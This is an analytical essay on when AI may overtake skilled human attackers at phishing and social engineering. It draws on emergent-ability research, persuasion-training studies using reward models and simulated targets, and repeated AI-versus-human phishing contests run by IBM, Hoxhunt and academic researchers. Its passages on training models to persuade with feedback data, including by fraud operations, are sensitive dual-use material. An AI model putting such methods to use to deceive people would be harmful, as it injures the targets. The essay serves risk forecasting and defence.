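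The survey doesn't settle whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity once computing power is taken into account, and Go is not among its 21 completed case studies. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of research ideas in which AI Impacts described Go ratings, "adjusted for hardware", as a particularly important case to check. The adjustment would remove the part of the jump that came from a large company spending far more on Go than anyone had before, and leave the part that came from better methods. It isn't clear how large each part is. The distinction made no difference to a professional who had to play AlphaGo, but it matters to a forecaster, who may be able to see a surge of spending coming.

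### Gaps between tests

When tests are rare, each one shows several years of progress at once. If a program starts 105 rating points behind a champion and gains 42 points a year, its expected score against the champion rises from 35% to 65% in five years. Anyone who saw only one test at the start and another at the end might report that the machine had suddenly overtaken the human, although its rating had risen by the same amount every year.

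A change in the test can also make progress look sudden. In 2008 the top rating on the Swedish list of chess programs jumped by about four years' worth of progress. A new version of the program Rybka had taken the lead at the same time as the organisers moved some programs to faster computers. The average program on the list gained 120 points. Both changes raised the top rating, so the ratings overstate how much chess software improved that year.

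### Emergent abilities in language models

In 2022 a debate began about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then did far better at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wei and colleagues warned that scoring only exact answers could disguise gradual improvement. But they didn't think this explained everything, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where answers can't be partly correct.

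A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. A model that gets each digit right with probability p gets a whole five-digit answer right with probability of about p^5. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When they instead scored each answer by how far it was from the correct one, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they also found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures.

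Schaeffer and colleagues also attributed sudden-looking jumps to a lack of data about large models, which is the same problem as infrequent testing. The GPT-3 models they could use had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. They had no data on models in the 26-fold size gap between the two largest.

Later studies found that better measures remove some jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on two broad exams during training. The models did no better than guessing until their average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and this threshold remained when scoring was continuous. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting values. Their addition results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. *Emergent Abilities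 in Large Language Models* (2025), a review by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, reached a similar conclusion.

A sudden gain in one model can look gradual when averaged over many. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters. It links sudden gains to when a model learns which parts of a text to focus on for a task. Each training run either succeeds or fails at learning a given skill, but larger models succeed more often, so the average over runs (ten in most such comparisons) rises smoothly with model size. The study covered only tiny models and narrow skills. Deceiving someone draws on many skills at once, and sudden gains in each may average out to gradual improvement.

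### Why a crossover in social engineering may be blurred

The outcome depends less on skill in phishing than in chess, because much of it depends on the target's attention and situation. The target may be on holiday, miss the message, or click on it without reading it. A far better attacker may therefore raise the success rate by only a few percentage points.

Suppose that of every 100 employees, five click on almost anything, 85 never click, and ten click only if the message persuades them. A human expert gets half of those ten to click, for a total click rate of 10%. An AI system with the equivalent of a 200-point Elo lead gets 76% of them to click, for a total of 12.6%. That lead would earn about three of every four points in chess, but here it adds fewer than three clicks per hundred emails. The log odds ratio between the AI and the human is 1.15 among the persuadable ten, but only 0.26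 across all 100 employees.

If AI began 200 points behind the expert and improved at chess's average pace, its click rate would rise from 7.4% to 12.6% over nine and a half years. Even then, an experiment would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead. Smaller studies would give conflicting results about who was ahead, and because click rates depend heavily on the message, a lucky choice of topic could hide several years of progress.

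Even perfect play in chess gives only a limited advantage over a good opponent. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes a hypothetical player who makes a mistake in only half of all games. That player would still score at least a quarter of the points against a perfect opponent, whose rating therefore couldn't be more than about 200 points higher. Phishing probably has a ceiling too, set by how many people see the message and are in a position to act on it.

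However, some of the 85 employees who don't click are only ignoring a particular message on a particular day, and a better attacker might reach them by choosing a better topic, moment or channel. The more of the outcome an attacker can control this way, the less blurred the crossover will be.

### Reasons to expect a sharper change

Success rates are more likely to rise suddenly for long attacks than for single emails. If a deception has ten steps and each must work, an attacker who succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the whole deception 11% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 95% raises the completion rate to 60%. The same arithmetic made GPT-3's ability to add look as if it had appeared suddenly. Real attacks don't fit this calculation exactly, because their steps aren't independent and a skilled caller can recover from a mistake.

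Response time may also be a threshold for AI phone calls. A voice system that pauses too long before answering may arouse suspicion, however convincing its words are. Once the pauses were short enough, years of progress in language models would improve its performance on calls all at once.

General-purpose models could also make the change abrupt, because one release can improve research, writing and conversation on the same day for everyone who uses the model. But AI Impacts fairly points out, against this kind of argument, that new software usually replaces something only slightly worse, so easy copying spreads a large improvement but doesn't create one. Attackers can also use AI for parts of the work long before it can do the whole job alone, which makes the effect more gradual.

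How sudden a crossover looks also depends on what is measured. In the AI Impacts survey, trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while trends closer to a product's purpose averaged 0.3. AI Impacts suggests that the measures people care about most might be smoother because people will spend heavily to pass a threshold if doing so would be very profitable, and the cost will offset much of the gain. By that reasoning, click rates are more likely to jump than criminal profits.

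A gradual crossover seems more likely for email, where there is limited room to improve on a competent message. A sudden one is more plausible for live calls and long deceptions, which have more steps and more ways to fail.

### What data would reveal a true jump

It takes several tests to detect a jump, because a jump is a departure from a trend. The same organisation would need to repeat its test every few months, with similar targets and similarly skilled human attackers. It should also keep an old AI system and rerun it alongside each new one. If the old system's results improve too, the test or the targets have probably changed. One security vendor's series of phishing contests contains a jump, and interpreting it requires these checks.

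Researchers should record replies, clicks, disclosed passwords and reports to the security team separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends looking for measures of progress that change before the visible jump, and separating easy cases from hard ones. If AI had been getting more replies for a year before it started getting more passwords, the sudden rise in passwords would be the end of a gradual process. Records of the model, the computing budget and the hours of human help would show whether a real jump came from a better method or more spending.

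The tests would also have to be large. With 1,000 targets on each side and success rates near 10%, the margin of error on the log odds ratio is about ±0.29, and a year of progress at chess's pace would add only 0.24. A test of that size could miss a normal year's progress but would catch a big jump. If the log odds ratio had been rising by 0.24 a year and then rose by 1.2 in six months, AI would have made five years of progress in half a year, a discontinuity of 4.5 years. AI Impacts would not count a jump that small, but it would be enough to take AI from clearly behind human experts to clearly ahead of them.

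## Does AI need practice with feedback to overtake human experts?

Task feedback is information about whether an attempt worked, which a learner can use to improve. Most machines that overtook human experts at games had an almost unlimited supply of it. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one. A social engineer has to practise on people, which is slow and expensive and may harm them.

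Mathematics and programming offer feedback nearly as good as in Go. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against a set of tests, so developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. If deception is one of those tasks, AI's progress at coding is a poor guide to when it will overtake skilled fraudsters.

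### How much a click teaches

Phishing does produce a clear signal, since the recipient either clicks or doesn't. But clicks are rare, so each email carries little information. Suppose one attacker's emails have a click rate of 2.25% and another's have 2.78%. The second rate is almost a quarter higher, which is a log odds ratio of 0.22. The number of recipients each attacker needs for a test to reveal this difference is

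n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The answer is about 13,700 recipients for each attacker, or 27,400 in total.

A Go player with the same log odds advantage would win about 55% of games, and around 670 games would be enough to detect the advantage. The phishing test needs about 40 times as many trials because nearly every email has the same result, no click, and each email tests only one attacker, while a game of Go tests both players.

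Most organisations don't have enough staff for such tests. The 19,500 healthcare employees in Ho and colleagues' study would have been too few for even one comparison in a month. The 192,840 university test emails that Hydari and colleagues analysed would have been enough for only seven. Learning which emails produce passwords takes far more recipients, about 56,000 for each attacker if one click in four leads to a password.

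The formula also assumes that recipients act independently, but colleagues talk to each other. In a 2013 experiment that Hydari and colleagues review, unsafe responses fell by 43% between the first week and the second, possibly in part because people warned one another. A tester could limit this effect by sending each department emails from only one attacker. But if departments have 50 people and their members behave even slightly alike (a correlation of 0.02), the test needs twice as many recipients.

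The sample sizes above are needed to confirm one improvement, but an AI system may learn something useful from fewer emails. Training can combine thousands of weak hints, even if none is statistically convincing on its own.

Long deceptions provide much less feedback to learn from. A fraudster who builds a false friendship for six weeks before asking for money can complete fewer than nine rounds of trial and error a year. Running thousands of conversations at once gives more results per round but doesn't make the rounds shorter. It is also hard to tell which of several hundred messages led a target to refuse to pay.

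*Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) describes studies of how real people respond to social engineering as expensive, slow and limited in the range of attacks they can cover. Collecting the data also raises ethical problems. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university that finds its phishing tests too simple. Its engineers train a language model on staff emails, send personalised messages and record who uses a fake login page. Getting better feedback this way requires reading people's correspondence and deceiving them more thoroughly. These ethical problems restrain universities and AI companies much more than they restrain criminals.

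### The sceptical argument

Some sceptics conclude that AI will remain poor at manipulating people even as it becomes excellent at other things. Language models learn about people mostly by reading what they have written, which may teach a model to predict what someone will do without teaching it how to change what they do. To give a model practice, a developer would need to hire enormous numbers of people, which the sceptics expect to be too expensive, or find a good substitute for them, which they expect not to exist. Without a scalable measure of how persuasive a reply was, developers can't train models to persuade people the way they train them to write working code. Likes and shares aren't an adequate measure, because a popular post may not have changed anyone's mind. Some sceptics add that AI has become no more persuasive since OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024.

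The argument fails if developers can measure persuasion at scale, or if general ability makes a model persuasive without practice. The largest experiment on AI persuasion provides some evidence for both.

### Training a model to persuade

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues. A typical conversation had seven turns and took nine minutes. The persuasive effect was the difference in final ratings, in points, between these participants and a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

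The researchers tried two ways of training models on persuasion data. In the first, they trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the second, they used 56,283 further conversations to build a reward model, a separate program that predicted how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one it rated highest.

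| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained differently | 3.50 |
| Reward model added to open Llama models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.59 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Imitating the most persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |

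Meta's open Llama models shifted opinions by 7.3 points without persuasion training, and the reward model made them about a third more persuasive. It also made a small model, with eight billion parameters, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across all their comparisons, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training after the initial stage increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%.

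This is strong evidence that researchers can measure persuasion at scale. At nine minutes each, the conversations behind the reward model would have taken about 8,400 hours. Paying participants £10 an hour would cost around £84,000, which is very little for an AI company. Such data may also be more useful than this method shows, because the reward model only chose among replies to the same instructions, and the persuading model was not trained on its choices.

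The results also contradict the claim that progress stopped with GPT-4o, though the sceptics are partly right about size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, up from 8.6 for the August 2024 version. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger, shifted them by only 10.5 and 9.1 points. Among commercial models, how the developer trained a model after the initial stage seems to have mattered more than its size.

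More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. The reward model reduced the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, and the newer GPT-4o's share was 12.5 points lower than the older one's. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Combining the most persuasive settings gave an estimated persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 16% across all conditions.

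The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, models persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, and made more mistakes as they did so. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. AI has beaten expert human persuaders the same way, by supplying information quickly.

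That mechanism may be of limited use in social engineering. A password request with 25 facts in it would look odd, and the participants, like Project Debater's audience, had nothing to lose by changing their minds. But with the reward model, the Llama models made only about 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 comes from comparing different instructions, but it suggests that the reward model was also selecting for something besides the amount of information. If that was tone or timing, it would be more useful to a fraudster than extra facts.

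### Can general ability replace practice?

The commercial models in the same study shifted opinions by 9.8 points on average with no added persuasion training. The open Llama models reached about 9.6 points with a reward model and thousands of hours of persuasion data. This suggests that general ability transfers to persuasion, but the commercial models may already have had some social feedback. Developers keep their training methods secret, and they commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which teaches the models what people like to hear.

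Other evidence on transfer comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it would take a skilled human, is doubling about every 3.6 months. That figure comes from tests made up mostly of software tasks with checkable answers. METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

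Models are nevertheless improving at this kind of work. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". METR had too few such tasks to show how fast models are improving.

Social engineering is easier to score than research judgement. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out a common argument that the quality of a research idea becomes clear only with time, since even expert reviewers often can't judge it. A fraudster, by contrast, finds out whether the victim paid. That result is as definite as the result of a software test, but it takes longer and costs more to obtain. A reasonable guess is that AI will improve more slowly at deceiving people than at coding, but faster than at choosing research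 directions.

### Practising on simulated people

A developer who can't practise on real people might use language models to play the targets. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning in simulated settings to make even small models much more persuasive in those settings. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a model trained against one set of simulated targets could also persuade simulated targets that weren't used in training. Neither result shows that the skill works on humans.

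An AI that practises persuasion on a simulated person for long enough will learn to exploit the ways the simulation differs from real people. Go programs don't have this problem, because a game between two copies of a program follows the same rules as a game against a human. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* criticises existing simulations as "unrealistically compliant or arbitrarily obstinate". *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) says that simulated users can be biased, drift away from their assigned behaviour and react strongly to small changes in their instructions.

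In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) had language models encourage greener behaviour in three groups of about 1,200: real Americans, simulated people with the same traits as those Americans, and simulated people with invented traits. Some received a fixed statement and others chatted with the model for up to five rounds. Both simulated groups changed their views significantly, while the real people barely changed theirs. The simulations of real participants came closer to the human results than the invented people did, but they still exaggerated the effects.

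A simulator that exaggerates how often people click can still be useful for training, as long as it ranks emails correctly. If simulated people click ten times as often as real ones but prefer the same emails, an attacker can learn which emails work best. Doudkin and colleagues found some similarity between the trends in simulated and human responses, but their topic was plastic waste and the environment. Whether this shortcut works depends on how well simulated employees rank real phishing emails, which that study didn't test.

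Better simulations may be possible. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) used records of 56,623 cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The researchers estimated how strongly each judge weighed new evidence and prior beliefs, then gave those estimates to a language model. This matched the real verdicts better than describing a character for the model to play, though the test was fairly easy because the estimates came from the judges' own verdicts. The researchers also found that persuaders trained against a mixture of simulated listeners did better on new cases than those trained against perfectly rational ones, so variety may partly compensate for the flaws of any one simulation.

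### Who already has real feedback?

Some companies record how real people behave, so they don't need to simulate them. The best evidence of what training on these records can achieve comes from advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta used ad clicks to train a small language model. Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture and audience, so Meta could see which text drew more clicks. It trained a reward model on pairs of these texts, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly.

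Meta then ran a ten-week trial that randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either the new model or an older one that had only learned to imitate good ads. Advertisers with the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view, a result that chance would produce about 3% of the time. Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions, so the figure reflects how they used the tool as well as the text it wrote. The trial didn't compare the model with professional copywriters.

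In phishing, a gain of that size would only raise a click rate from 2.25% to 2.40%, and a test would need about 157,000 recipients in each group to detect the difference. Meta could learn from such small differences because thousands of people see each ad. Even Meta found purchases too rare to train on and used clicks instead. A phishing company would have the same problem if it tried to train on captured passwords, as would a fraudster who tried to train on payments.

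Firms that run phishing simulations hold the most relevant data. A firm that sends a monthly test to a million employees collects 12 million results a year, enough for over 400 comparisons between emails that could each distinguish a 2.25% click rate from a 2.78% one. It also knows who reported the message, and sometimes who entered a password. At least one vendor has continually refined an AI phishing agent while testing it against human red teams. But the data only covers employees of organisations that buy security training, and it includes little about conversations because the tests are usually single emails.

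AI companies can also get feedback from their users' conversations. Some users ask a chatbot to challenge their opinion and later write that it convinced them, which gives the company a measure of success without an experiment. But those users invited the argument and chose to report the result, so they aren't much like the targets of a fraud. Public posts also provide feedback. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a model to explain why one tweet did better than another. That teaches a model what attracts attention, which matters for phishing even if it doesn't change anyone's beliefs.

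Large fraud operations may have the best feedback, because they see which approaches end in payment. The result for the small Llama model suggests that they could use this feedback without a leading AI company's resources, though they would need organised records and some technical skill. Their data on the longest deceptions would still be sparse and slow to arrive.

### Human experts learn from poor feedback too

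Poor feedback also limits the human experts AI has to beat. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree about expert intuition, concluded that it deserves trust only when the situation contains reliable clues to what will happen and the expert has had long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Experienced fire commanders can often tell that a building is about to collapse, and nurses in a neonatal unit could spot infections before blood tests did. Stockbrokers and long-range political forecasters don't develop comparable skill, however experienced they are. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers that expertise emerges only under particular conditions.

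Red teamers who write phishing emails often lack those conditions. If one sends an email to 500 employees and 2.5% of them click (12 or 13 people), the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, so an excellent email and a mediocre one could easily get the same click rate. After dozens of campaigns, the red teamer may have firm opinions about wording that are based largely on chance results. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

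Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he examined patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. Similarly, a red teamer who always writes urgent messages and always gets some clicks might conclude that urgency works without ever trying a calmer message.

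A phone call gives much better feedback than a mass email. The caller hears hesitation or suspicion within seconds and can try something else. The caller has also been practising conversation since childhood. The final result may still be rare or delayed, but the caller gets many useful signals along the way. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not others. The same red teamer could be an expert on the phone but little better than a competent amateur at wording a mass email.

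Machines tend to do better than people when the available clues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared expert judgement with simple statistical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the experts in only eight, with no difference in 65. Statistical methods can find faint patterns in large numbers of cases and apply them consistently, whereas people miss them or apply them inconsistently. Bulk phishing also involves weak clues and large numbers of cases. But statistical rules need reasonably stable conditions, and the conditions for phishing change as employees learn to recognise old tricks.

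Human experts learn from every reply on the phone, but their skill at email may rest on very little evidence of what works. AI therefore needs less practice to overtake them at email than on the phone.

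## What happened when the same phishing contests were repeated?

We would therefore expect AI to overtake skilled humans at email phishing first. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, and a team of academics led by Fred Heiding have both tested this more than once, with newer AI each time. Humans clearly won both groups' first contests, in 2023. By early 2025, Hoxhunt's AI was ahead, and the academics had found a tie. But the human scores also fell between rounds, and both groups changed their tests, so the results don't measure only how much AI improved.

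### The starting point in 2023

In 2023, IBM ran a one-off contest in which its red team and ChatGPT each wrote a phishing email for a global healthcare company. The red team, which usually spends about 16 hours on such an email, researched the company online and based its pretext on a recently launched staff wellness programme. ChatGPT took five minutes and knew only the targets' industry.

Each email went to more than 800 employees. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* gives click rates of 14% for the human email and 11% for the AI email, a log odds ratio of about −0.28. With 800 people on each side, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.57 to +0.02, so IBM was right to call the human win narrow. Employees also reported the AI email as suspicious more often.

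IBM credited the win to emotional intelligence, personalisation and a short subject line. One pair of emails can't show which of these mattered, or whether the wellness programme was a better topic. Two other organisations had agreed to take part but withdrew after seeing the emails because they expected too many staff to click.

Hoxhunt's first contest, in March 2023, was much larger. Its red team and ChatGPT each had one afternoon to write emails from the same brief, and Hoxhunt sent four from each to 53,127 users of its training platform in more than 100 countries. All eight were in plain text with little branding, because ChatGPT couldn't imitate logos. The click rate was 4.2% for the human emails and 2.9% for the AI ones, a log odds ratio of −0.38. Hoxhunt gave the human lead as "around 45%" in one place, which is correct, and as 69% in another, which is the AI click rate as a share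 of the human one.

### Hoxhunt's later rounds

For the next two rounds, Hoxhunt replaced ChatGPT with its own AI agent, code-named JKR. According to Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025), the agent had information about each recipient, such as their role and country, and tried to write an email they would click on. The company kept refining the agent between rounds and sent 70,000 of its emails in each round.

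| Round | AI click rate | Human click rate | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | −0.38 |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | −0.09 |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | +0.22 |

Hoxhunt reports that AI went from 31% less effective than humans to 24% more effective, and calls this a 55% improvement. The change is actually 55 percentage points. AI's click rate went from 0.69 times the human rate to 1.24 times, so it improved by nearly 80% relative to humans.

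In November 2024, AI was already better at fooling beginners, but human emails were much more effective against people with over six months of training. The overall winner therefore depended on how many of the targets were beginners. By March 2025, AI did at least as well as the red team at every level of experience.

Hoxhunt's users have had far more practice at spotting phishing than most employees, because they get a test email about every ten days. Baker and Cartier (2026) report in *Phishing Trends Report (Updated for 2026)* that the typical click rate is 20% before a company adopts Hoxhunt's training and 3% after a year of it. At a workplace with little training, AI might have overtaken this red team by November 2024 or earlier.

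### Why the lead changed hands

AI's click rate fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, from 2.9% to 2.78%, while the human red team's rate fell by almost half. On the log odds scale, AI gained 0.60 on the red team. The fall in the red team's rate added 0.64, and the fall in AI's rate subtracted 0.04.

Most of the fall in the human rate happened before November 2024. AI's rate also fell over that period, but by less. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the human rate hardly changed and AI's rose by about a third, which accounts for 0.29 of AI's 0.31 gain relative to humans. This was the only interval in which AI's emails became more effective in absolute terms.

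Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing*, published a month after the results, also discusses the absolute click rates. It interprets the rates for human-written phishing as a sign that people had become almost twice as good at spotting it, and notes that everyone in the test had been through Hoxhunt's training. Because the click rate for AI-written emails was still below its 2023 level, the paper concludes that people had become better at spotting those too. Osterman Research wanted to see the same test on people with conventional training, and expected the next round to be the most informative.

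Because Hoxhunt changed its method after 2023, it argued that the comparison between AI and humans is more informative than the absolute click rates. This is reasonable, because if users become warier or fewer of them are beginners, both click rates fall but the comparison within each round is still fair.

A change in the mix of users could easily have halved the human rate. In the 2023 round, the least trained users clicked on over 14% of emails and experienced users on 2% to 4%. Suppose beginners click on 14% of emails and everyone else on 2%. An average of 4.2% would then mean that 18% of recipients were beginners. If that share fell to 2%, the average would drop to about 2.25% without any individual becoming more careful.

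A refined agent with personal details about its targets is also unlikely to have written less convincing emails in 2025 than ChatGPT did in early 2023. The later rounds were probably harder for both sides. That counts against Osterman Research's conclusion about AI emails, because both the emails and their readers changed.

However, comparing the two sides only cancels out changes that affect both equally. If users had spent two years learning the red team's habits, its emails would get fewer clicks without the team becoming any less skilled. An AI with an unfamiliar style would have an advantage, which might fade as people got used to that style. Hoxhunt makes a similar point in *Fight AI with AI*, a page that advertises the agent, where it says that employees in most training programmes soon learn to recognise a small library of reused templates. The March 2025 result is good evidence that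 AI's emails beat this red team's emails among these users, but weaker evidence that AI gained 0.60 against a fixed standard of human skill.

AI also appears to have improved faster towards the end of the series, gaining 0.31 in the four months to March 2025, slightly more than in the previous 20 months. The human rate held steady, so the season or a general change in users' alertness probably didn't cause this. But Hoxhunt didn't report rerunning the November agent in March, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from a better model, better instructions or a better choice of topics. The earlier gain includes the switch from ChatGPT to the agent, so it isn't a reliable measure of normal progress either. The series is therefore a poor basis for projections.

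### What the agent was compared with

The agent wrote some of its emails from scratch and produced others by improving phishing emails that humans had written. Hoxhunt reports a single click rate for both kinds, so the result shows that an attacker with this agent and a stock of human emails can beat the red team, but not that AI can do so by itself. For example, if half were improved human emails with a click rate of 3.3% and half were new emails with a rate of 2.25%, the average would be about 2.78%, as in March 2025, but AI working alone would only have equalled the red team. The new emails could just as well have had the higher click rate.

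Hoxhunt says even less about the human-written emails. It doesn't state how many it sent in the later rounds, how many people wrote them, or whether it assigned recipients at random. It mentions 2.5 million users, but 70,000 AI emails can have reached only a small fraction of them. The 2025 report also gives the 2.5 million figure for the 2023 test, although the original report gives 53,127 recipients. Hoxhunt's *AI Phishing Attacks Now 24% More Effective Than Humans* gives the number of AI emails in 2025 more loosely, as "50,000+".

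Despite these gaps, AI's lead probably wasn't a fluke. If recipients acted independently, the lead would be statistically clear even with only 5,000 human-written emails. A more serious problem is that those emails may not have been the best the red team could do. Hoxhunt describes the agent as taking over from "traditional attack libraries", which suggests that the human emails were templates for general use. If so, AI's advantage may have come largely from writing to each person individually. A red team with time to research every target might have done better, though no red team could do that for 70,000 people.

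Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the agent as part of its training. In its favour, it published two human wins before an AI one. But it also used the 2023 human win to sell training, telling customers they could stay calm if they already had a good programme. Since either result could serve as an advertisement, the missing details matter more than which result Hoxhunt might favour.

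### A 2026 round without figures

The next round that Osterman Research was waiting for may have taken place. Hoxhunt says in *Fight AI with AI*, updated in July 2026, that its agents beat elite red teams in its "2026 testing". It cites its 2026 trends report, by Baker and Cartier, as the source, but that report doesn't compare AI with a red team. The win is plausible, given how much AI models improved after March 2025. But Hoxhunt gives no click rates, so we can't tell whether the lead grew or shrank, or whether AI finally passed its 2023 click rate.

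Baker and Cartier looked for signs of AI in samples of real phishing emails that had got past companies' filters and that employees had then reported. They found signs in 4% of the emails in November 2025, 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. They looked only for surface clues, such as neatly labelled code, so these shares are rough.

Most of these emails were more polished versions of familiar mass phishing. Criminals often tried to personalise messages automatically, but the software sometimes failed and left a placeholder where the target's details should have been. Nine months after Hoxhunt's agent outperformed its red team, the AI phishing that reached ordinary inboxes was still much cruder than the agent's.

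### From a heavy defeat to a tie

The academic contests were far smaller than Hoxhunt's, but the researchers randomly assigned people to groups and described their methods in much more detail. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues recruited 112 people around a university and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each of four groups got a different email offering a coffee-shop gift card, and anyone who hadn't clicked after three days got the same email again.

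One group received an ordinary phishing email already in circulation. A second received an email that GPT-4 wrote from a brief request. A third received an email that the researchers designed by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules that one of them, Arun Vishwanath, had developed for making deceptive messages credible and relevant to their targets. For the fourth group, the researchers used the V-Triad to guide and improve GPT-4's work.

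The team ran the later study in 2024 and published it in 2026. It had 101 participants and a similar set of groups. This time Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI emails, using a profile of each target that the team's software compiled from the internet.

| Type of email | 2023, all participants | 2023, active participants only | Later study, all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic scam | 19% | 28% | 12% |
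| AI alone | 30% | 44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69% | 79% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43% | 81% | 56% |

The 2023 study has two sets of figures because many participants may never have seen the email. Only 77 of the 112 responded to a follow-up message, so the researchers also calculated click rates without the people who had neither clicked nor responded. The figures sometimes given in summaries, 37% for GPT-4 and 74% for the experts, are midpoints between the two sets. The log odds ratio is about −1.6 with either set, so AI lost by far more than in the other 2023 tests.

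Whether to count all participants or only active ones matters more for GPT-4 with human help. Heiding and colleagues concluded that this combination did as well as the human method or better. It did so among active participants, scoring 81% against 79%, but among all participants it scored 43% against 69%. The figures for all participants are safer to use because everyone who clicked counted as active, so a group's click rate affected who was included in the active figures.

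The gap between GPT-4 and the experts is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with about 28 people in each group. But it reflects only two particular emails. The expert email named the recipients' university and GPT-4's didn't, which the researchers could have fixed by slightly changing their prompt. They estimated that the GPT-4 method would take five minutes for all 112 targets and the expert method 590 minutes. The experiment therefore compared a quick first attempt by AI with careful human work, and did not show the best that GPT-4 could do.

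### How much a tie among 101 people can show

In the later study, Heiding and colleagues found that AI and the experts had almost identical click rates: 53.8% and 54.2%. But with about 25 people in a group, a click rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) ≈ 0.20

or about 20 percentage points either way. The difference between the two groups is more uncertain still, at about 28 points either way. The log odds ratio is close to zero, but its confidence interval runs from about −1.1 to +1.1. The data would fit a human lead almost three times as large as the one in Hoxhunt's first round, or an AI lead five times as large as the one in its March 2025 round.

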